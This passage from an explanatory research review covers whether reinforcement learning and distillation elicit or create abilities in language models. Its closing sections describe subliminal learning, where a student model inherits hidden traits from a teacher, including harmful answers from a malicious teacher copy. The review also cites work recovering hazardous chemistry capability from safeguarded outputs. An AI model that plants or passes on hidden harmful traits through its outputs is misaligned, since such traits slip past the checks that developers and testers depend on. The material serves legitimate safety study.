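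In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains why base models appear to catch up. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which uses the pass@k formula but counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT, the reasoning a model writes before its answer) are right.

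They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR model made from it. Checking so many solutions by hand was impractical, so they had a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge each one several times. On the usual pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

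The other tests gave weaker results. On MATH500 and AMC 2023, the base model soon solved most problems with sound reasoning, so RLVR had little room to improve on it. RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because many of that test's questions are about physics and need answers in a freer form than the whole numbers used in training.

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain how a reward for right answers can improve reasoning. It assumes that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's attempts reason soundly, and these reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent. The average reward is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. Attempts with sound reasoning earn more than this on average (0.9), and the others earn less (0.2). GRPO therefore reinforces sound reasoning on average,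 even though the reward depends only on the answer.

This theorem is as consistent with elicitation as with the creation of new abilities. If no attempt contained sound reasoning, training would have none to reinforce. The theorem also allows flawed reasoning to survive. In Wen and colleagues' own run, many correct answers to easy problems still rested on flawed reasoning after 180 training steps.

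The experimental result is a more serious challenge to Yue and colleagues, who had anticipated the problem but checked few solutions. They read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For AIME 2024 they had only six clear cases, of which five were valid. CoT-Pass@K covers far more solutions but relies on the judge. It requires reasoning to be complete as well as correct, so it may penalise a base model that skips steps. Neither objection to maths scores explains the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

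### Training for longer

Another possible explanation is that most RLVR experiments end too soon. Mingjie Liu and colleagues developed ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) to test this. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject and stopped before the model could explore properly.

Long training runs tend to make a model's answers more and more alike, which leaves it fewer new solutions to learn from. ProRL counters this with several changes to GRPO. One concerns the penalty for moving away from the base model. ProRL periodically resets the penalty's reference point to the current model, which lets the model drift further over time. In the reweighting formula, two full rounds with β at 0.1 have the same effect as one round with β at 0.05.

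The ProRL team reported new patterns of reasoning, along with some loss in pass@k. Tests by Wu and colleagues in *The Invisible Leash* support both findings. On three kinds of puzzle, including colouring graphs and transforming rows of coloured cells, ProRL-1.5B-v1 kept its lead over its base model up to the largest number of attempts tested. ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 39 non-mathematical problems and nine mathematical ones that its base model never solved. These gains are real but small compared with the losses. Four of ProRL's eight authors also worked on *The Invisible Leash*, so bias against the method is unlikely.

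Longer training can also undo gains. Wu and colleagues found that some models solved more problems than the base model on AIME 2025 and Minerva partway through training, but fewer at the end.

### Combining skills the model already has

Researchers can rarely be sure what a base model learned in pretraining when they use ordinary maths tests, but artificial tasks give them more control. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, asked whether a model that can perform two operations separately can learn through reinforcement learning to apply one to the result of the other. The model had to predict how the operations would change a string of characters. For example, if g doubles every letter and f reverses the string, g turns "ab" into "aabb" and f turns that into "bbaa".

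Yuan and colleagues conclude that models can acquire "genuinely new skills" by composing old ones. Whether such a combination counts as new depends on the definition, since the model already had the component skills. Under Li and Liu's standard, it is new if the base model could not practically produce it. That standard also suits safety testing, because testing each skill separately would not show what the derived model could do with them together.

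Other experiments suggest that models need some help before they can learn composition through reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. After the model learned from examples of two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved its performance on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. A likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the model completed too few of the longer chains to earn rewards it could learn from, which would match the result of *Primitives and Paths*.

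Training on separate skills seems to be less useful than training on tasks that combine them. In the experiments of *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on individual maths skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69 per cent, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that required two of them at once. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on the individual skills might not be enough for the combined tasks. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* is more optimistic about reinforcement learning, which it says improves performance on unfamiliar combinations of steps more than SFT does, though the steps themselves are familiar.

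### Help at the edge of the model's ability

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every answer in the sampled group is wrong, yet these are the problems that would extend its abilities.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, try to get around this. They give the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those it solves rarely or not at all. They then choose 20 problems near the limit of its ability, ten just within it and ten just beyond it, and train the model on a teacher's solutions to them. Next, they train it with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeat this cycle three times.

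Averaged over five models and three maths tests, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) rose by 9.8 percentage points compared with the base models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The five base models together left 538 test problems unsolved. The new models solved 226 of these but left 350 problems unsolved in total, so they must have failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

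This is good evidence that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves within a fixed number of attempts. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself, because the solutions came from a teacher. The main comparison includes the base model, ordinary RLVR and the full method, but no model that received only the teacher's solutions, so we cannot tell how much the later reinforcement learning contributed.

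The base models' low scores are another reason for caution. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues considered good enough to judge competition maths, scored only 15.2 per cent on MATH500 with one attempt and zero on AIME 2024. Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.7 per cent on MATH500, about half the score Yue and colleagues measured. The prompt or a limit on output length may have lowered these scores. If so, some of the improvement may come from adapting to the test conditions.

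The figures are also inconsistent. The test scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply that it left about 53 problems unsolved, but Cai and colleagues count 86. The test scores still show a clear overall improvement, so the finding that performance improved is more trustworthy than the figure of 226.

### Thirteen parameters

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) asked how small a change to a model can still improve its reasoning. They developed TinyLoRA, an extreme form of low-rank adapter that adjusts only the strongest directions in each of the model's weight matrices, using fixed random patterns. The trainable numbers set how much of each pattern to apply, and the whole network can share them.

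Researchers used GRPO to train 13 parameters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights. The model then scored 91 per cent on GSM8K, within 5 points of the score from full training. Its average over six maths tests, most of them harder than GSM8K, rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, about two thirds of the gain from training every weight.

Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 26 bytes, as much as 26 letters of plain text. That is far too little to store methods for solving maths problems, so the result is some of the strongest evidence that RLVR often elicits existing abilities. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mainly needed a change of style, such as writing longer solutions.

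Training so few parameters with SFT improved the model much less, to 83 per cent on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues think this is because SFT trains the model to reproduce every detail of the example solutions, relevant or not. The reward in RL carries at most one bit per attempt, which directly indicates whether the answer was right.

The size of the improvement on GSM8K is uncertain. The base model's score is 76 per cent in the paper's discussion but 88.2 per cent in its results table, which lists 76.0 per cent for a smaller model. The gain is therefore either about 15 points or less than four. Either way, the base model could already solve most of the problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks on which a base model always fails.

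Qwen models may also have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during pretraining, so a tiny update might work by helping the model recall answers. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility because Qwen responded far better than Llama to small updates, needing about a tenth as many trained parameters for the same performance. They also mention architecture and pretraining as possible causes of the difference. They did not test on AIME 2025 or any other set that clearly postdates Qwen's training, so they cannot rule out recall.

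Memorisation is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Llama reached 85 per cent on GSM8K with only 500 trained parameters, or a kilobyte, and Wen and colleagues found improvement on AIME 2025 with a larger Qwen model, although with full training. Even if the models were recalling answers, the base models would already have contained them, so the small update would still be evidence of elicitation, though of memorised answers rather than reasoning.

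Contamination can also distort the pass@k comparisons. If a problem was in the base model's training data, many attempts give the model many chances to recall the solution. This would make its reasoning look broader than it is and RLVR look less useful.

### New attention heads

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied how training changes the use of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information from one position in a text to another. Every 100 training steps, they identified which heads mattered when a small Qwen maths model worked on AIME problems. SFT brought many new heads into use, most of which stayed in use. GRPO brought in only a few, and these came and went as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of existing pathways, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

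These heads are new only in the sense that the model now uses them for the task, since training does not add parts to the network. The evidence that they improve reasoning is mixed. When Park and colleagues switched off such heads in a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent, a difference of one problem. In a model with 7 billion parameters, switching off such heads raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent.

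### Why the studies disagree

The base model's initial success rate probably explains more of the disagreement than any other factor. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the base model of ProRL-1.5B-v2 had already solved 91 per cent of the maths problems, so RLVR had little room to show any expansion. Sun and colleagues found a large expansion on Manufactoria puzzles, where their base model had solved none.

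In the clearest cases of reinforcement learning extending a model's abilities, though, the model had help reaching its first successes: partial credit on Manufactoria, a teacher's solutions in the work of Cai and colleagues, and examples of short chains in *Select and Improve*. Developers can easily add this kind of help. Testers should therefore not assume that reinforcement learning will keep a derived model within its base model's limits.

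Exploration during training also matters, but the simple remedies that Yue and colleagues tried had limited effects. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 improved pass@128, but the base model still overtook the RLVR model. Making the RLVR model's answers as varied as the base model's narrowed the gap but did not close it. Adding a penalty for drifting from the base model made pass@128 much worse. Yue and colleagues point out that programs such as AlphaGo Zero learned Go by trial and error alone, but that a language model has vastly more possible moves to choose from. Most outputs very unlike the base model's are nonsense and earn no reward.

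Training length has no consistent effect. More steps reduced pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' experiment, but ProRL's long training produced some lasting gains on puzzles. The difference may be due to the kind of task. Pretraining data contains a lot of mathematics, so RLVR may have less to add in mathematics than on puzzles that are rare in that data.

Researchers also disagree about programming, where lucky guesses are not much of a problem. Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems. Wen and colleagues cite the AceReason-Nemotron paper, which reported that its RLVR model kept its lead on a newer version of the same test. The two studies used different models, training data and problems, so it is unclear which of these explains the conflicting results.

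Almost all of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, because long reinforcement learning runs on larger ones are too expensive for most research groups. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed smaller updates to get close to their best performance, which suggests that more of their abilities may be latent. It is still unclear whether larger models also gain more new abilities from reinforcement learning.

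## Experiments with distillation: what a student takes from its teacher

In distillation the teacher supplies the solutions, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to find them itself. Distillation transfers some abilities "with minimal performance loss", as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, puts it in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). But experiments have also produced students that only sounded like their teachers, and some that scored worse than before distillation.

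### How a student learns from a teacher

To distil a model, a developer first collects a large set of questions, such as competition maths problems or requests people typed into a chatbot. The teacher answers each question, sometimes several times. The developer may discard answers that fail a check, and then trains the student on the rest with ordinary SFT, which makes the student more likely to produce each token of the teacher's text.

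The text may be only a final answer, or it may include the teacher's chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace. The student can learn very little from a bare answer, such as 17, about how to solve the next problem. A trace shows which steps the teacher tried, how it checked them and when it abandoned an approach.

Training on a teacher's text can teach a student something it would almost never produce itself. For example, a model completes the earlier ten-step proof only once in 10^20 attempts, because it gets each step right only once in 100 tries. When the student trains on step seven, it already has the teacher's first six steps in context, so it only has to learn how to continue from there. Its loss on each step is log2(100), or about 6.6 bits, so the whole proof comes to about 66 bits, which one written example can supply.

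The student still has to produce all the steps in order when it works alone. If training raises the probability of each correct step to 0.9, the student completes a ten-step proof about 35 per cent of the time. If training raises it only to 0.5, the student succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. It must also continue from its own earlier steps, which may contain mistakes that never appeared in the teacher's text.

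A developer with access to the teacher's output probabilities can get more out of each token. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.8 as the next word and "then" a probability of 0.2. A written answer contains only one of the two, but the probabilities show the student both. Training then minimises

loss = −Σ p_teacher(v) × log2 p_student(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If the student gives the two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its loss is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits. The lowest possible loss is about 0.72 bits, which the student reaches when its probabilities match the teacher's. In this simple form, the method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

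### The share of the gap recovered

A student's gain means more when we know how far ahead the teacher was. Researchers therefore often report the share of the gap that training recovered:

share recovered = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

If a student's score rises from 20 to 35 and the teacher scores 50, training has recovered 15 of the 30 points between them, or half the gap. A share above 1 means the student has overtaken its teacher, and a negative share means it got worse. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure and reports that training on harmless outputs recovered about 40 per cent of the gap in hazardous chemistry between an open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

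The result depends heavily on the "before" score. Suppose the student scored 20 partly because of a poor prompt, and a better prompt would have given 30. Training would then have recovered only (35 − 30)/(50 − 30), or one quarter of the gap. The measure is also unstable when the teacher scores only slightly higher than the student. If the student goes from 20 to 21 and the teacher scores 22, the share is again one half, but the one-point gain could easily be noise.

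### Early students copied ChatGPT's style

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed that their model reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether such students had really become more capable.

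ChatGPT's users could not see its output probabilities, so the researchers had to use its text. They gathered tens of thousands of conversations and answers that people had posted online or collected for research. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of this material.

At first the students looked impressive. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

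Automatic tests contradicted them. On MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), Natural Questions (facts found in Wikipedia) and HumanEval (programming problems), the students did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse, and more training data did not help. The share of the gap recovered was therefore about zero or negative.

The students had mostly learned the style of ChatGPT's answers. Asked how one machine learning method improves on another, ChatGPT and the best student both gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the student's was entirely wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject could easily miss the errors. Human raters credited the students with abilities they did not have, whereas testers of derived models usually worry about overlooking an ability.

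Gudibande and colleagues had more success with a narrower goal. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained LLaMA on those alone. LLaMA's accuracy on the real test rose sharply and came close to ChatGPT's. Some of the gain may come from the scoring, which accepts only exact matches and so favours short answers. But the base model's prompt included three worked examples showing the format, so format is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

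The paper concluded that developers should improve open models by building better base models, since a larger base improved results far more than extra imitation data did. It also argued that a student could hardly absorb everything ChatGPT knew from a training set about 1,000 times smaller than the pretraining set. That argument applies to copying a teacher's abilities in general, since the Natural Questions result had shown that a student could learn a great deal about one kind of task from data concentrated on it.

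### Learning from reasoning traces

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made much better use of this in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1 and several smaller models distilled from it. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was the model that stayed ahead of its base at every number of attempts in Yue and colleagues' comparison. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, a paper submitted to ICLR 2026, lists its training as SFT on 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning of the student. Most distillation projects since then have followed the same plan, in which each example has a question, a long reasoning trace and an answer.

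The paper comes from OpenThoughts, a project that builds public datasets for this kind of training. Its third dataset, OpenThoughts3, has 1.2 million examples in mathematics, programming and science. The teacher was QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table compares the student before and after training. It also includes DeepSeek's model of similar size, which started from a different base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

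| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (base) | OpenThinker3-7B (after training) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 15.0% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 8.0% | 53.3% | 38.0% |
| HMMT February 2025 (maths) | 2.0% | 42.7% | 25.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | 16.3% | 51.7% | 34.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 24.6% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Average of 12 tests | 24.0% | 55.3% | 42.9% |

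The most striking result is on HMMT, a competition for secondary school students, where the model's score rose from 2 per cent to more than 40 per cent after SFT. A tester who saw only the base model's score would probably have concluded that it could not do such problems. The researchers did not use HMMT, AIME 2025 or the later LiveCodeBench problems while choosing their data, and they removed training examples that closely resembled test questions. They are therefore unlikely to have simply tuned the dataset to these tests.

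The scores don't measure how many of the problems the base model could have solved with hundreds of attempts, so they aren't enough to determine whether training elicited an existing capability or created a new one. The experiments that led to the final dataset offer some clues.

### What the student gets from more data

OpenThoughts reports more than 1,000 experiments to find out which data works best. In a typical one, the researchers produced 31,600 examples in a particular way, trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and measured its average score on eight tests. DeepSeek-R1 was the usual teacher in the smaller experiments. The next table shows a few of the results, along with the base and final models' average scores on the same eight tests.

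| Training data | Code | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17% | 46% | 29% |
| 31,600 SQL (database) examples | 7% | 34% | 25% |
| 31,600 coding examples, hardest questions | 28% | 56% | 46% |
| 31,600 maths examples, questions that draw long answers | 13% | 66% | 49% |
| 1.2 million mixed examples | 43% | 84% | 63% |

The final dataset is about 38 times as large as those in the experiments, and models trained on it score far higher. Size is only part of the reason, since the final dataset also combines subjects and uses a different teacher, but the researchers report significant gains from size alone. One way they got more data was to sample several answers to each question from the teacher, which enlarged a source at least sixteenfold without new questions.

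The choice of questions also mattered. The student averaged 41.3 per cent on the eight tests when its coding questions came from the two best sources, and 36.4 per cent when the same number of examples was spread over 16 sources. None of the methods tried for removing bad answers helped significantly. This would make sense if the student mainly learns how to work through a problem, since a trace that ends in a wrong answer may still contain many sound steps.

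The third row of the table is better evidence of elicitation. Training on coding questions alone raised the science average from 29 to 46 per cent, although answers to coding questions contain little physics or chemistry. Most of the scientific knowledge behind the improvement must already have been in the base model. That model scored no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test with four options, so its score was a poor measure of how much science it had stored.

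A teacher's test scores are also a poor guide to what its students will gain, so someone outside the project can't estimate a student's abilities from those scores alone. QwQ-32B scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on the reasoning tests but produced better students. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* therefore treats the choice of teacher as something to test.

Distillation is often only the first stage of training. Two of the models in the paper's comparison, AceReason-7B and Skywork-7B, started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and were then trained with reinforcement learning. They averaged 52.9 and 51.6 per cent over the 12 tests, about ten points above the distilled model's average. OpenThinker3-7B did slightly better than both with SFT alone, so a student with better data can match one that has also had reinforcement learning.

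### Exact reasoning or a summary

If reasoning traces are such good training data, a company can limit what others learn from its models by showing users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace. OpenAI tested how much this affects the transfer of cyber capability in an internal study published on 20 November 2026.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the company's models help people with coding and defensive security, and that a student trained on many such answers may acquire skills that are also useful for attacks. If so, a developer could not make a student safe just by checking that its training text is harmless. This would be true even without subliminal learning, in which a student picks up traits that the text never mentions.

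Every training run in the study began with the same pretrained student, so differences in starting weights cannot explain the results. In one condition, the student learned from the teacher's final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use, which users normally see. In the other, it also learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces. OpenAI trained the students first with SFT and then with a round of reinforcement learning.

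After SFT, the students with the exact traces usually did better. After reinforcement learning, the results depended on the inference budget, which is how much computation a model may use on a task. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish news report, says that the student with exact traces was ahead only at the largest budget tested, and that the other student did better at smaller ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, based on a news agency report, says that the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets", which is compatible with the first account but leaves out that the ranking reversed at lower budgets. O’Shei (2026), in the blog post *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, doesn't mention the budget, which makes the finding look stronger than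 it was.

The reversal may have happened because a student that trains on full traces learns to reason at length, which helps only if it has room to finish. If it tends to write 30,000 tokens before answering, a limit of 10,000 will cut it off. A student that trains on summaries may learn to be brief, which is an advantage when computation is scarce. Reinforcement learning could also have let the second student work out some of the steps that the summaries left out. We can't tell from OpenAI's results which explanation is right.

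OpenAI takes the results to suggest that protecting reasoning traces can limit the transfer of cyber capability. The evidence is fairly weak. OpenAI ran the study itself, nobody has replicated it, and the company has a commercial interest in keeping its models' reasoning private. The press reports give no scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The comparison also measures only what the exact traces added. Both students learned from the teacher's answers and tool use, so the student trained without the traces may also have gained a great deal.

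Knowing that the results depend on the inference budget is still useful to testers. A tester who had tried both students only at a small budget would have misjudged which was more capable at a large one. A derived model that seems no better than another in a test with little computation may be much better when given more.

### When training on a teacher lowers the score

Learning from a stronger model can also make a student do worse. In the OpenThoughts experiments, training on DeepSeek-R1's answers to SQL questions lowered the student's average in all three subjects. Its code average fell from 17 to 7 per cent, although SQL is a kind of code. One maths dataset even lowered the maths average, from 46 to 39 per cent.

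R1 is much more capable than the student, so a weak teacher can't be the explanation. The student may have picked up an unfamiliar way of reasoning that it could not yet use well. Its earlier training had given it its own habits for solving problems and for setting out and checking the work. A modest number of examples on a narrow subject might be enough to replace those habits but not enough to make the new ones effective.

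Gudibande and colleagues give a similar explanation for the scores that fell in their experiments. They had trained their students on conversations, while the tests required a quite different kind of answer. Training on more conversations sometimes lowered the scores further.

A low score on one test can also hide a large improvement elsewhere. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* includes a student trained on a million examples from Nemotron Nano, another public dataset. Its average over 12 tests rose from 24.0 to 47.3 per cent, but its score on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, fell from 12.7 to 2.1 per cent. Random guessing among ten options would score 10 per cent, so a model that scores 2 per cent is probably failing to give a usable answer, perhaps because it runs out of space while reasoning or states its answer in a form the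 marking program rejects.

A fall in the score after distillation does not prove that the student has lost the ability. A tester can check for unfinished or badly formatted answers, or let the model give longer answers. The tester can also briefly train the model on answers it wrote before the distillation, to questions unrelated to the test. If the score recovers, the student still had the ability, and a later developer could bring it out just as easily.

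### Facts that the student half knows

Facts differ from methods of reasoning because a student usually can't work out a fact it has never seen. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) measured how quickly a model learns facts and whether already knowing them partly helps. The facts came from a medical reference list rather than a teacher model, but the training was ordinary SFT, as in distillation.

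Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue that gives each of about 19,000 medical features its own code. Ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251. The codes suit an experiment because each answer is either right or wrong and can't be deduced. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 of the terms with a low-rank adapter, making 20 passes through the set, with five differently worded questions for each term.

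Before training, they asked the model for each code 50 times with random sampling. If at least one answer was correct, they counted the fact as latent knowledge. The model is unlikely to meet this standard by luck, because even if it always named a real code at random, it would give the right one within 50 tries only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

The base model's single most probable answer was correct for 22 of the 800 codes, or 2.8 per cent. After 20 passes through the data, the model had learned 71.9 per cent. It needed an average of 2.9 passes to learn a latent fact and 11.4 to learn any other. The more often the base model had been right in the 50 samples, the sooner it learned the fact. Facts it had given in at least 10 per cent of the samples took one pass on average.

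Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi adjusted for how often the terms and codes appear in medical papers and databases, because facts that are common in medical writing might be both latent in the model and easy to learn. Latent knowledge remained the strongest predictor. In any given pass, the model was about 2.7 times as likely to learn a latent fact as an otherwise similar one (the paper's abstract gives 2.6). The effect varied during training, so this ratio is an average over the whole run.

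By the end, the model had learned 98.4 per cent of the latent facts, but also 69.7 per cent of the others. Sampling the base model was therefore a good way to predict which facts it would learn quickly, but it did not reliably rule out that the model would learn a fact at all. Some of the supposedly unknown facts may also have been partly known, since fifty failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 6 per cent, by the same standard as before.

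Training a model on one set of codes barely helped it with others. In a second experiment, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 codes from the Gene Ontology, a similar catalogue for genes and proteins, and tested it on 379 that it had neither known before nor seen in training. It got only 5.8 per cent of these right at some point, and latent facts were again more likely to be among the correct answers. By contrast, training on coding questions had improved the OpenThoughts student's science scores by 17 points. A student's training data is therefore a better guide to which arbitrary facts it has gained than to which skills.

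The same figures may help explain why ChatGPT's early imitators learned so few facts. With five questions per term in each pass, Llama needed about 15 exposures to learn a latent fact and 57 to learn an unknown one. Gudibande and colleagues trained on each conversation only once, and most facts in a broad collection of chats probably appear just a few times. The two experiments used different models and settings, so the numbers don't transfer exactly. But a student could learn far more facts from a dataset that repeats a few thousand of them many times than from a much larger one that mentions each only a few times.

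## Experiments on side effects: behaviours the training data did not ask for

The experiments so far measured how much a derived model improved at a skill its developers were trying to train. Training can also change behaviour unrelated to its purpose. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that never mentions the trait. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

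### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Most later work follows their procedure. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría describe and repeat it in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

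The researchers first give a teacher model a trait, either by fine-tuning it or with a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's question). In one such prompt, they tell the model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards any reply containing anything but correctly formatted numbers. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and ask it to name its favourite animal. They also train a control student in the same way on numbers from a model without the trait, to measure how much of the change comes from training on numbers at all.

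In the original experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, students named owls more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent without this training, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Harmful traits can spread the same way. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers generated by a malicious copy of itself, and the trained model's rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 29.5 per cent.

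Most experiments test for a favourite animal because this preference is harmless and easy to count. Nature Asia reports that the original researchers consider such traits simplistic and want further work on how models might pass on more complex ones.

### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's, even if those outputs are unrelated to the trait.

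A simplified version shows why. Write Δ for the small change to the base model's weights that gave the teacher its trait, and J for a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any set of questions, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about JΔ. A student that starts as a copy of the base model and takes one small step to reduce the square of this difference changes its weights by

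δ = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a positive step size. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is then

δ · Δ = η |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, if their outputs already agree, stays where it is.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that the step must be small enough for the student to end up closer to the teacher. If a student has only two weights and its teacher differs from it only in the first, by 1, the squared distance between them is 1. Moving the student by 0.1 towards the teacher in the first weight and by 0.2 in the second reduces the squared distance to 0.9² + 0.2² = 0.85. A step ten times as long in the same direction would instead increase it to 4.

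The argument depends on both models having the same J, or nearly the same. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the overlap could then be negative. The theorem also does not establish how large the effect is, so a student may move towards its teacher but not far enough for anyone to notice the trait.

### The effect varies by model and by trait

In September 2026, van der Weijden and colleagues reported their replication on three open models from different companies: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. They trained students on 10,000 filtered replies for each trait and repeated the training with five random seeds. They also added actors and politicians to the list of preferences and tried chess moves in place of numbers.

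The main finding held on Qwen, which showed the largest effects. The control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers about politicians, while the student of a teacher that favoured him did so in about 78 per cent. Gemma showed smaller effects and Ministral almost none. Preferences transferred less well through chess moves than through numbers. When the teacher favoured certain animals, including elephants and tigers, the Qwen student became less likely to name them.

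The training sometimes disrupted the student's answers in other ways. Qwen usually answered the animal question with a single animal, as asked, but did so only about half the time after training on numbers from an animal-loving teacher.

Single digits carried the trait more strongly than three-digit numbers did. The researchers had expected the opposite, because single digits leave less room for a hidden signal. They suggest that a smaller set of possible answers concentrates the signal.

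### Many weak pushes in one direction

Liu and colleagues explain subliminal learning as a gradual drift. They compare how the student responds to a prompt that gives it the trait with how it responds to neutral prompts, and treat the difference as a direction inside the model. During training, they measure how far the student moves along it. They also score each of the teacher's replies by its preference gap:

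gap = ln P(reply | trait prompt) − average of ln P(reply | neutral prompt)

The gap is positive if the trait prompt makes the reply more likely. Individual replies can have negative gaps, but the average over the teacher's own replies can't be negative, because it equals a KL divergence.

Suppose loving owls raises the teacher's probability of writing a 7 from 0.10 to 0.12. The average gap is then 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.10) + 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.90), or about 0.002 per number. For a list of ten numbers, the total gap averages about 0.02 but varies by chance by about 0.2, so a single list is almost no evidence of the preference. Over 10,000 such lists, the total is about 210 and the chance variation only about 21. This may be why van der Weijden and colleagues could hardly tell individual sequences apart. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at separating a panda-loving teacher's sequences from the control's,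 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

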